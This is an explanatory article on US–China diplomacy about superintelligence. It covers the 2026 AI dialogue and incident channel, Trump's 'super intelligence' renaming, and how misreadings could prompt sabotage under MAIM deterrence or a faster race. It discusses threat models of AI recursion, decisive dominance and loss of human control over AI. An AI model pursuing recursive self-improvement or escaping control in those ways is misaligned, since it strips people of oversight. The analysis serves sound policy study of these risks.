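# US–China diplomacy on superintelligent AI: dialogue, measures and alert channels to prevent misreading

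## What superintelligence means to each government, and what could be misread

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreement that any such system exists. The United States and China have the strongest AI industries, and each government watches the other for signs that it is trying to build superintelligence. Diplomacy on superintelligence aims to keep the two governments from misreading each other. Officials and outside experts estimate what the other country is building, hold talks, agree on measures to reassure each other, and set up ways to send warnings. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents.

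An American analyst studying new satellite photographs of a plain in northern China might see eight long halls, rows of cooling units and a substation that could supply a city, all on a site that was farmland last year. The analyst would recognise a very large data centre but would still have to work out what it is for.

Photographs of a Chinese data center cannot show whether it is meant for building superintelligence. A company that rents out servers, a company that trains chatbots, and a ministry with secret orders to build superintelligence before the Americans do would all need halls, cooling and a substation. An analyst in Beijing studying pictures of a building site in Texas has the same problem.

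From above, either analyst can estimate compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. People measure it in operations, chips or, for a whole building, megawatts. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, take large amounts of compute, and companies sell access to them every day. So a great deal of compute in one place is weak evidence of anything unusual, because ordinary commercial work would need it too.

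The worst case an analyst considers is a national superintelligence programme, meaning a state-directed effort to build superintelligence for national advantage, openly or in secret. The broader term "strategic project" covers any AI project, public or private, that a rival could reasonably see as a threat to the balance of power. All other commercial or scientific AI work is ordinary development, even when progress is rapid.

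The word "reasonably" is open to interpretation. Ownership does not settle the question, since a private company with enough compute and a stated aim of building superintelligence might worry a rival government as much as a ministry would. A Chinese official could call such a company a strategic project, and an American official could answer that it is a business selling subscriptions. Both would have the facts right, and no definition will end that dispute.

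The analyst raises a false alarm if she mistakes ordinary development, such as halls that serve online shoppers, for a strategic project. She produces a missed warning if she reports a shopping business when the ministry is there, and so fails to notice a strategic project. With the same photographs, she can make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

Misperception was a prominent cause of the bloodiest wars of the twentieth century, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory. The proceedings also describe false alarms that nearly started a nuclear exchange. The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) holds that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and that this prospect deters such bids. If so, a state could sabotage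 a rival because it mistook other AI work for a bid for dominance.

### One name for two things

Until September 2026, American officials could use "superintelligence" to mean something other than AI in general. On 22 September, Trump announced that his administration would rename AI "super intelligence", or SI, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. A week later he signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. They don't have to rewrite older documents, so the same technology is "AI" in a federal report from August and "SI" in one from October.

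The new name changes nothing in law yet. The executive order's full text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in a US statute. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, explains that this meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. That would seem to include spam filters. The technical meaning is much narrower. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes superintelligence as a theoretical stage at which machines surpass human intellect in every domain.

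The order itself blurs the two meanings. Its definition is a plain relabelling, but in the preamble Trump says that today's frontier systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", which reads like a claim about what the machines can do. The definition may not last. Trump's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities in the preamble. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress can change the statute, and that the order leaves open whether anyone outside government will see the proposal. A later presidential action could still replace the working definition inside the executive branch. "SI" might therefore drift towards the technical meaning during the same weeks that the two governments planned to hold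 their next talks, and Beijing might not learn of it at once.

The September agreement already has two names. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text comes from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese State Council text |
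|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Channel | for SI incidents | for AI incidents |

Chinese usage suggests that Xi did not accept the new term, "super intelligence". State news agency reports such as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) keep to "artificial intelligence". In the Chinese business press, the headline of Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026) uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The White House claimed that the two sides had agreed to the new term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump himself made a weaker claim, writing that Xi "seemed to like" the name (Hindustan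 Times, *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’*). China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording, and The Straits Times noted that Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version.

Trump's phrase "super intelligence" is easier to confuse with the technical term "superintelligence" in Chinese than in English. A careful reader of English can tell them apart by the space, though a listener can't. The literal Chinese translation of Trump's phrase, 超级智能, is also the standard Chinese word for the technical term.

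Two invented sentences show what can follow. The first might come from a press release:

> The Department of Energy will open the nation's largest SI facility next year.

Under the order's definition, this announces a large computer centre for any kind of AI, perhaps weather forecasting. A reader in Beijing who takes SI in the technical sense would conclude that the US government is about to open a superintelligence laboratory on a set date and presumably has smaller ones already. The reader would take this as official confirmation of a national superintelligence programme.

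The second might arrive over the new channel at night:

> We are reporting an SI incident at a government laboratory.

The sender may mean that a software agent has got into a hospital's website, while the recipient may think that the United States has built a superintelligence and lost control of it. Such events are easy to misjudge even without the naming problem. A text from CISS, Tsinghua University's international security centre, warns that where mistrust is deep, one side could easily take an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

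Two US texts use "super intelligence" in ways that could be misread. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, opens with a hotline for when "a super intelligence system goes dangerously wrong". The next paragraph explains that the term means AI, but the article later mentions talks on "advanced super intelligence", and it is unclear what that means. On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the leaders of six technology companies. The name suggests a joint government and industry plan to build superintelligence, but according to Arnold & Porter's summary, the accord contains voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models.

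The risk of misreading is probably low among the diplomats. The foreign ministry's statement shows that Beijing knows about the renaming, and anyone senior enough to sit in the dialogue will have heard of it. The risk is greater among people further from the talks, such as a military analyst who works from machine translations or an official who reads a 2026 document some years later.

The opposite misreading may be more serious. Chinese readers who have learned to treat every "SI" as plain AI will miss it when an American official does mean superintelligence. Trump is also removing the term that would distinguish the two. In an October post, he announced that the government would soon ban the term "artificial intelligence" from "all relevant documents, and everything else" (Reuters, *Trump says he will ban term artificial intelligence*, The Korea Times, 2026). Officials who mean superintelligence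 in the technical sense will have to say so each time.

### Measures and meetings

Governments that fear this kind of misreading can use confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as advance notice or an exchange of data, that reduce a rival's uncertainty without limiting arms or technology. The practice developed during the Cold War. Shoker and colleagues give examples such as direct telephone lines for nuclear crises, invitations to watch military exercises that might otherwise look like preparations for an attack, data on troop movements, and rules for how hostile navies should behave when they meet at sea. They group the measures into communication and coordination, observation and verification, cooperation and integration, and transparency, and note that many fit more than one category. Most are voluntary, so governments can agree on them quickly and change them easily, but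 can also easily drop them. States' reluctance to reveal their capabilities is another obstacle. With AI, companies hold most of the relevant information, so a promise between governments may achieve little unless the companies take part.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and could itself serve as a confidence-building measure. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come eventually, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust.

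Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In track 1 talks, officials meet officials, and what they say commits their governments, or at least makes it embarrassing to back out. The September dialogue is track 1. China's commerce ministry, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, names Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the officials who would establish it. Track 1.5 talks bring officials together with outside experts. The officials usually speak in a personal capacity, so they can try out an idea without committing to it. Track 2 talks are for outside experts only, such as scholars, retired officials and businesspeople. They can say more because they don't have to defend it in public, but they can't promise anything on a government's behalf. The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) has published a consensus paper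 from an expert dialogue on the digital economy held in October 2025. The two delegations agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no single country can address alone, but their agreement didn't require any government to act.

### The two AI sectors

In the United States, private companies build the frontier models, and several say openly that superintelligence is their goal. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was beginning to aim for it. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs the same year, and a start-up founded in 2024 is called Safe Superintelligence. The government's position is less defined. Berkowitz reports that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is to beat China, and The Straits Times reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Beijing sees companies that announce superintelligence as their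 goal, a president who wants to win, and a government that now widely uses the term "super intelligence", and could easily conclude that there is a national programme behind it all.

China's public language is different. A speech on Fudan University's website gives the national aim as an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035, with AI always under human control. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi used much the same formula at the White House in September. Chinese officials had also warned about control earlier. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from MIRI, an American research institute that worries about superintelligence, quotes China's UN ambassador comparing unregulated AI to "a runaway wild horse" in 2023. These statements fit a country that wants AI in its factories and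 schools. But a government with a secret programme could make them just as easily, so an American analyst can give them only modest weight.

Chinese companies mostly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The state favours this, and in August 2025 China's cabinet issued a policy for spreading AI through the economy that stresses the value of a thriving open-source ecosystem (State Council, 2025). Foreign analysts can test open-weight models themselves instead of trusting a press release, but they see only what a company chose to publish.

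Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules several times. The controls slow Chinese developers, but they also make Chinese companies' behavior harder to interpret. A company that cannot count on next year's supply has a commercial reason to stockpile chips and keep quiet about where it got them, and an analyst would expect the same behavior from a hidden state project.

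McGuire estimated in VOA in the autumn of 2026 that the United States keeps an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This is one expert's judgement, and it does not give the lead in months. If he is right, the gap is narrow enough for each side to imagine that a single project it failed to notice would change who is ahead. A wider gap would let Washington misjudge a data centre or two without much danger.

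## How a wrong estimate could lead to sabotage or a faster race

A wrong estimate does harm only when a government acts on it. A government that believes its rival is close to superintelligence might sabotage the rival's project or rush to build superintelligence first. If the belief is false, it will have attacked a nuclear power without provocation or started a race that the rival was not running.

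### The case for deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) in early 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Schmidt used to run Google. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

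A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could come to dominate its rivals by developing new weapons faster than they could counter them, and might find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. Dominance would require a sudden jump in military power because, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, other states could keep up with gradual gains by running their own projects. The new weapons would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route to a sudden jump in power is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next.

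Each government watches for a rival's superintelligence project because the stakes are so high. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's proponents, describes a scenario in which Beijing overtakes the American labs and comes close to recursive self-improvement, which it treats as a national security emergency for the United States. A government watching for such a project must take superintelligence seriously, spot the project early enough to act, and distinguish it from ordinary AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to at least be interested, because intelligence services spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake.

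A government that finds such a project then sabotages it, with anything from a cyberattack to a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects easy targets today because the data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, most labs guard their secrets badly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The damage also has to last long enough to matter, and a leader has to be willing to order the sabotage against a country with nuclear weapons.

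The last step is deterrence, in which a government that expects sabotage should decide against the bid. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, lists seven conditions for a threat to deter. The state making the threat must be able to monitor a red line and explain it clearly, and must have the means and the will to act. The other side must respond to costs and benefits, stand to lose more from the penalty than it would gain, and have no way to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line. According to the paper, MAIM in its current form fails this test.

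The possibility of false alarms adds an eighth condition. A country that does not cross the line must be safe from attack. If its rival might attack an ordinary data centre by mistake, the country gains little by holding back and may decide to build superintelligence anyway.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American research institute, also disputed the last step. They observed that a state which gives in to the threat of attack loses its programme, just as it would if the attack succeeded. Carrying on at least leaves a chance of finishing, so the threat may not stop anyone. They called the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warned that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early and set off an escalation.

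Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even when the project goes ahead. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. Its rivals can start with mild interference and escalate to show how seriously they take the matter. They can also tie the harshest threats to the riskiest methods, such as recursion, which gives the builder a reason to avoid them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they say is the coercive act.

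The self-defence argument holds only if there was a bid for dominance. Sabotaging a cloud service in the sincere belief that it was such a bid is still aggression. Other parts of the reply could make such mistakes more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project against sabotage and dismisses demands for transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a company has ordinary reasons to guard its models, such as theft, and to refuse a foreign government's questions. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an engineer whose cooling system fails for no clear reason will not learn from the failure which line her company crossed or who drew it.

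### Why the watching may fail

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold challenges the assumption that rivals can see enough of each other's AI progress. In his example of an overestimate, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead. He also describes an underestimate, in which American spies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. Part of the problem is that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress. Better indicators might ease that part, but Arnold's other objections would remain even with a perfect list of indicators.

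Sabotage needs a period in which the project is visible but unfinished, and a breakthrough could shrink that period to almost nothing. Abecassis thinks recursion, in which AI systems design their successors, might take only days or weeks, so a rival that waited for it to begin would be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Neither figure rests on experience, because nobody has seen a recursion. Even a slow one would help a rival only if the rival noticed it starting, and satellite photographs can't show whether people or machines are designing the next model. Arnold describes how this time pressure could lead each government to conclude that it had better attack first, because it expects the other to attack if superintelligence seems close.

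The work is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs that develop frontier models, and each spreads its work out to some degree. He thinks China has the easier task because American labs are badly secured and an open society puts more limits on domestic counterintelligence. The United States can learn something from the models Chinese companies release openly, but would find the companies themselves harder to infiltrate. If he is right, Washington has to guess more than Beijing does.

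Spies are supposed to fill those gaps, but spying creates its own risks. A spy who can find out how advanced a lab is can often steal the technology behind its progress. The lab's government cannot easily tell whether the spy came to assess the project or to steal from it, and theft speeds up the rival's project. Arnold recalls that botched missions nearly led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War, even though the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying. He also expects governments to lie. China might understate its progress to avoid sabotage, and if the United States discovered the lie, it would have reason to doubt China's next reassurance, even if that one were honest.

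MAIM, in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage, seems to need a level of security that nobody controls. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) worry that this arrangement stays stable only while governments can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. Labs would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but not so secure that foreign governments couldn't see in. A company that improved its security for good reasons could therefore make the arrangement less stable. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high, though they also count slower AI development among its advantages.

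Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of what Arnold says about poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs. They reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without a theory of deterrence, and that the MAIM proposal includes verification and talks about red lines to reduce them. This is a fair defence of the theory but not much comfort to the two governments, because everyone in the exchange agrees that bad information could push a state into attacking too early.

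### A worked choice between waiting and sabotage

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that a rival's new site houses a project close to superintelligence. The numbers here are invented, and only their proportions matter. The government would lose 100 if the rival gained a monopoly on superintelligence. If it sabotages the site, it loses 30 through retaliation and diplomatic damage, whether or not the project is real, and it stops a real project 70% of the time.

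If the government waits, it loses 100 when the project is real and nothing when it is not, so the expected cost is 100*p*. If it sabotages the site, it pays 30 for certain and still faces a 30% chance that a real project survives. The expected cost is then 30 + 30*p*. The two are equal when

100*p* = 30 + 30*p*, so *p* = 30/70, or about 43%.

Above that, sabotage looks cheaper. If it costs only 20, the threshold falls to 20/70, or about 29%.

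| Probability that the project is real | Cost of waiting | Sabotage at a cost of 30 | Sabotage at a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 36 | 26 |
| 30% | 30 | 39 | 29 |
| 40% | 40 | 42 | 32 |
| 50% | 50 | 45 | 35 |

In both versions, the government would attack even if it thought the project was probably not real. In the version where sabotage has the smaller downside, it attacks once it sees a 30% chance that the project is real. If that estimate is sound, seven in ten such attacks would hit ordinary development. A leader could order these attacks without panicking or misjudging the odds.

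The threshold is the cost of sabotage divided by the loss that sabotage can be expected to prevent. Sabotage with a low cost can therefore be tempting even when it rarely works. If a cyberattack cost 5 and had a 20% chance of preventing a loss of 100, the threshold would be 5/20, or 25%. A government might therefore require the least evidence for the quiet methods that seem least likely to start a war.

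The model treats *p* as known, but an agency that reports 40% could as easily have reported 50%, which would reverse the decision at a sabotage cost of 30. It also assigns the same cost to hitting an ordinary data centre as to hitting a real project. A country attacked for nothing may well conclude that it needs superintelligence for protection, and start the kind of project it was wrongly suspected of having. The model also leaves out the rival's calculations and third countries. A rival that expects an attack may strike first, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' work.

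The biggest omission is the chance to find out more before acting. At a probability of 50% and a sabotage cost of 30, the government's best choice has an expected cost of 45. Suppose it could first get a truthful answer about the site. It would attack only if the project were real, at a cost of 60, and would otherwise incur no cost, so its expected cost would fall to 30. That reduction of 15 is half the cost of the sabotage. The government would need time to ask and some reason to believe the answer.

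### How a false alarm could start a race

A leader who would never bomb a data centre might still pay for a crash programme to build superintelligence, much as wartime fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American programme to build one. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders see a 90% chance that they could control a superintelligence and a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, which they regard as equally bad. Leaders who put national survival first will go ahead, accepting the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one.

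Suppose better information would have lowered the 20% estimate to 5%. The United States would then have accepted a 10% risk to avoid a 5% one. China would see the American programme and correctly raise its own estimate.

*The Manhattan Trap* addresses people who want the United States to race. Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then argue that these same assumptions make racing dangerous. A China that understood the stakes would see the American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. A jump sudden enough to give a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over every other American institution. Secrecy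 does not help, because China can keep pace by copying the project if its spies get in, and has more reason to use force if they don't.

On this view the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which contradicts their description of the game.) A country's only good reason to race is therefore the belief that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better by racing even if its rival held back.

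If *q* is the probability that the rival is racing, holding back is worth 10(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 2(1 − *q*) + *q*. Holding back is better until *q* reaches about 89%, which leaves plenty of room for error. But the threshold depends heavily on the zero assigned to holding back while the rival races. If a government fears total subjugation and scores that outcome −100 instead, the threshold drops to about 7%. If it also scores racing together at −100, because its leaders expect a race to end in catastrophe for everyone, holding back is better at any *q* below 100%. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous when leaders believe they could survive a race but would not survive being defeated.

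Katzke and Futerman are hopeful that governments can avoid the false alarm. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their paper, argues that imperfect checks would be enough because a superintelligence project would need huge dedicated infrastructure that looks quite different from normal AI development. Arnold's evidence suggests otherwise, and his case seems stronger because commercial AI also needs very large data centres.

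A false alarm of this sort may already be under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a widespread American belief that the two countries are racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks. Yet Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has loosened its chip controls more than once. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created and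 promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence.

The public record can't rule out a secret programme, but whether or not one exists, China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the Americans are racing. An official commission's call for a new Manhattan Project is the kind of thing that would persuade it. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race: a country might lose it, it might lead to war, or people might lose control of the AI. They expect hurried developers to spend less time and money on control, and the two countries to find it harder to work together on safety research. A race would also encourage secrecy, which would hinder public debate about the risks.

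### Would either state attack, and would anyone win?

Several analysts think the talk of sabotage is overblown. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence and question whether governments have the foresight to act against a racing rival. Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still theoretical, and that cyberattacks might not work. They also find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

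All of this makes an open strike unlikely for now. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that a report from the Washington think tank CNAS suggested such strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. A machine wrote the entry, so it is poor evidence of what CNAS recommended, but a reader in Beijing might take it at face value.

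It is easier to imagine a false alarm leading to covert sabotage than to a missile strike. A crash AI programme is easier still to imagine, since it needs only a budget and a frightened government. A faster race therefore looks more likely than an attack, though an attack would probably do more immediate damage.

The other doubt is about how much a country would gain by building superintelligence first. In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly argues that a country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole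 arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, which would not end with the first AGI. Wildeford and Delaney note that the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a short lead into an enormous one.

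Nobody can settle this by experiment, but the risk of misreading depends more on what leaders believe than on who is right. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A state could attack a harmless project, or exhaust itself in a race, because it expected an advantage that did not exist. If both governments shared Fearon's doubts, false alarms would matter much less. In the worked example, if a monopoly caused a loss of 40 instead of 100, it would never justify sabotage that caused a loss of 30.

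Frelinger and Mueller would rather make the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. In the example, if resilience cut the chance of successful sabotage from 70% to 30%, attacking would never be better than waiting. MAIM's defenders fear such resilience because they would read a heavily protected project as a bid for dominance. A government that saw its rival reinforcing data centres would have to guess whether the rival was preparing for a race or trying to calm one.

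## Finding out what each country is building

Neither government has announced a national superintelligence programme. A secret one is possible, and both governments have published plans and speeches that a suspicious reader could mistake for plans for one. Analysts therefore have to separate what a government has ordered, funded or built from what others have inferred about its motives.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what a real American programme might look like. The US government would move AGI development into a single project under its direct control, possibly without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct the supply of materials and compel firms to accept defence contracts, so the government could claim so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model.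 Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people disagree about whether the act allows this. She describes American AI development in 2025 as mostly private and lightly supervised, unlike the country's early work on nuclear weapons and space flight.

### The United States

The 2024 proposal for a new Manhattan Project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and cannot spend money or give orders. AI Frontiers noted that it was the commission's top recommendation that year. A reader in Beijing might give it too much weight, because when an official body in China publishes a bold proposal, the leadership has often approved the idea already. Commissions in Washington publish many proposals, and Congress ignores most of them.

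Trump made the same comparison in November 2025, when his order launching the Genesis Mission called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on that data, and build software agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The target fields include fusion, new materials and biotechnology, and the order doesn't mention building superintelligence. But the same department maintains America's nuclear warheads, and a platform that automates research in those fields could also automate research on AI. A Chinese analyst couldn't tell from the order whether anyone planned to use the platform that way.

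Spending doesn't settle what a country is building either, because private companies can now openly outspend a secret weapons programme as large as the Manhattan Project. The day after Trump took office in 2025, he announced his support for Stargate, a privately funded plan for data centres. AI Frontiers reports that Stargate's investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, while the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money.

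The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a role in testing frontier models. The NSA's director decides, with the help of classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme voluntary in form but the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

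This looks like a safety check to an American bank. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so a Chinese officer might see a spy agency getting a month's head start with the best hacking tools and a list of unfixed flaws. It would be reasonable for the officer to worry about cyberattacks, but the head start is poor evidence of a project to build superintelligence.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, is a committee with 120 days to write a report. The risks it will study and the groups it will consult suggest that it is not a secret weapons project. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-president and the defence secretary are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which describes a reported charter because the White House had released few details. The committee will study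 risks to banks, power supplies, farming and water, and consider whether AI labs should have a legal duty to report security breaches. Clayton will also consult consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force's name and chairman give a misleading impression of its purpose. The name resembles that of the Space Force, a branch of the armed services that Trump created in 2019. Trump wrote that the new force would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and Clayton, its chairman, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* includes both remarks but also explains that the force will not be a research laboratory. A Chinese reader who saw only the quotations would conclude that America's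 top intelligence official was in charge of winning a race to superintelligence.

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department added a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as a law-enforcement unit meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal gangs and fraudsters. An analyst who searches US documents for "super intelligence" will also find America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services, because the White House used the new term for that too, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The Hindustan Times links the name to a domestic problem, AI's poor public image, and cites a poll in which 73% of people said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

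Outside experts add to the confusion when their advice looks like government policy. In September 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised a RAND paper in *Import AI 473* (2026), a newsletter issue with "The US's superintelligence strategy" in its title. The paper urges the United States to keep its options open and to build tools for understanding frontier AI at home and abroad. RAND does a great deal of work for the US government, but nobody in government has adopted the paper's advice as policy, although the newsletter's title alone would suggest otherwise.

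The public record therefore shows private companies racing each other, with a government that encourages them and has started to test their products. It shows no American programme of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse describes. Some observers infer closer government involvement. Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the administration was working closely with leading developers so that the government could take control as AGI approached. Chinese analysts could certainly believe this too. But Triolo's claim is an inference about what officials would do later, and none of the four official steps gives them that control.

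### China

China's State Council published a national AI plan in 2017 that aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $150 billion at the time. The plan calls for civilian and military developers to share technology, but its measures of success are mostly industrial. American politicians often cite the 2030 date as proof of a race, although the government wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT.

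China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 promotes the use of AI, aiming for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government could pursue those targets while hiding a superintelligence project, but the two would compete for scarce chips, since a chip that runs a factory's software all day can't also train a frontier model.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues AI Plus. When the Communist Party's leaders proposed the plan in October 2025, they called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. This is evidence of a crash programme to develop chips, but not of one to build superintelligence, because a country that has lost access to the best foreign chips would want its own even if it only planned to build phones or cars.

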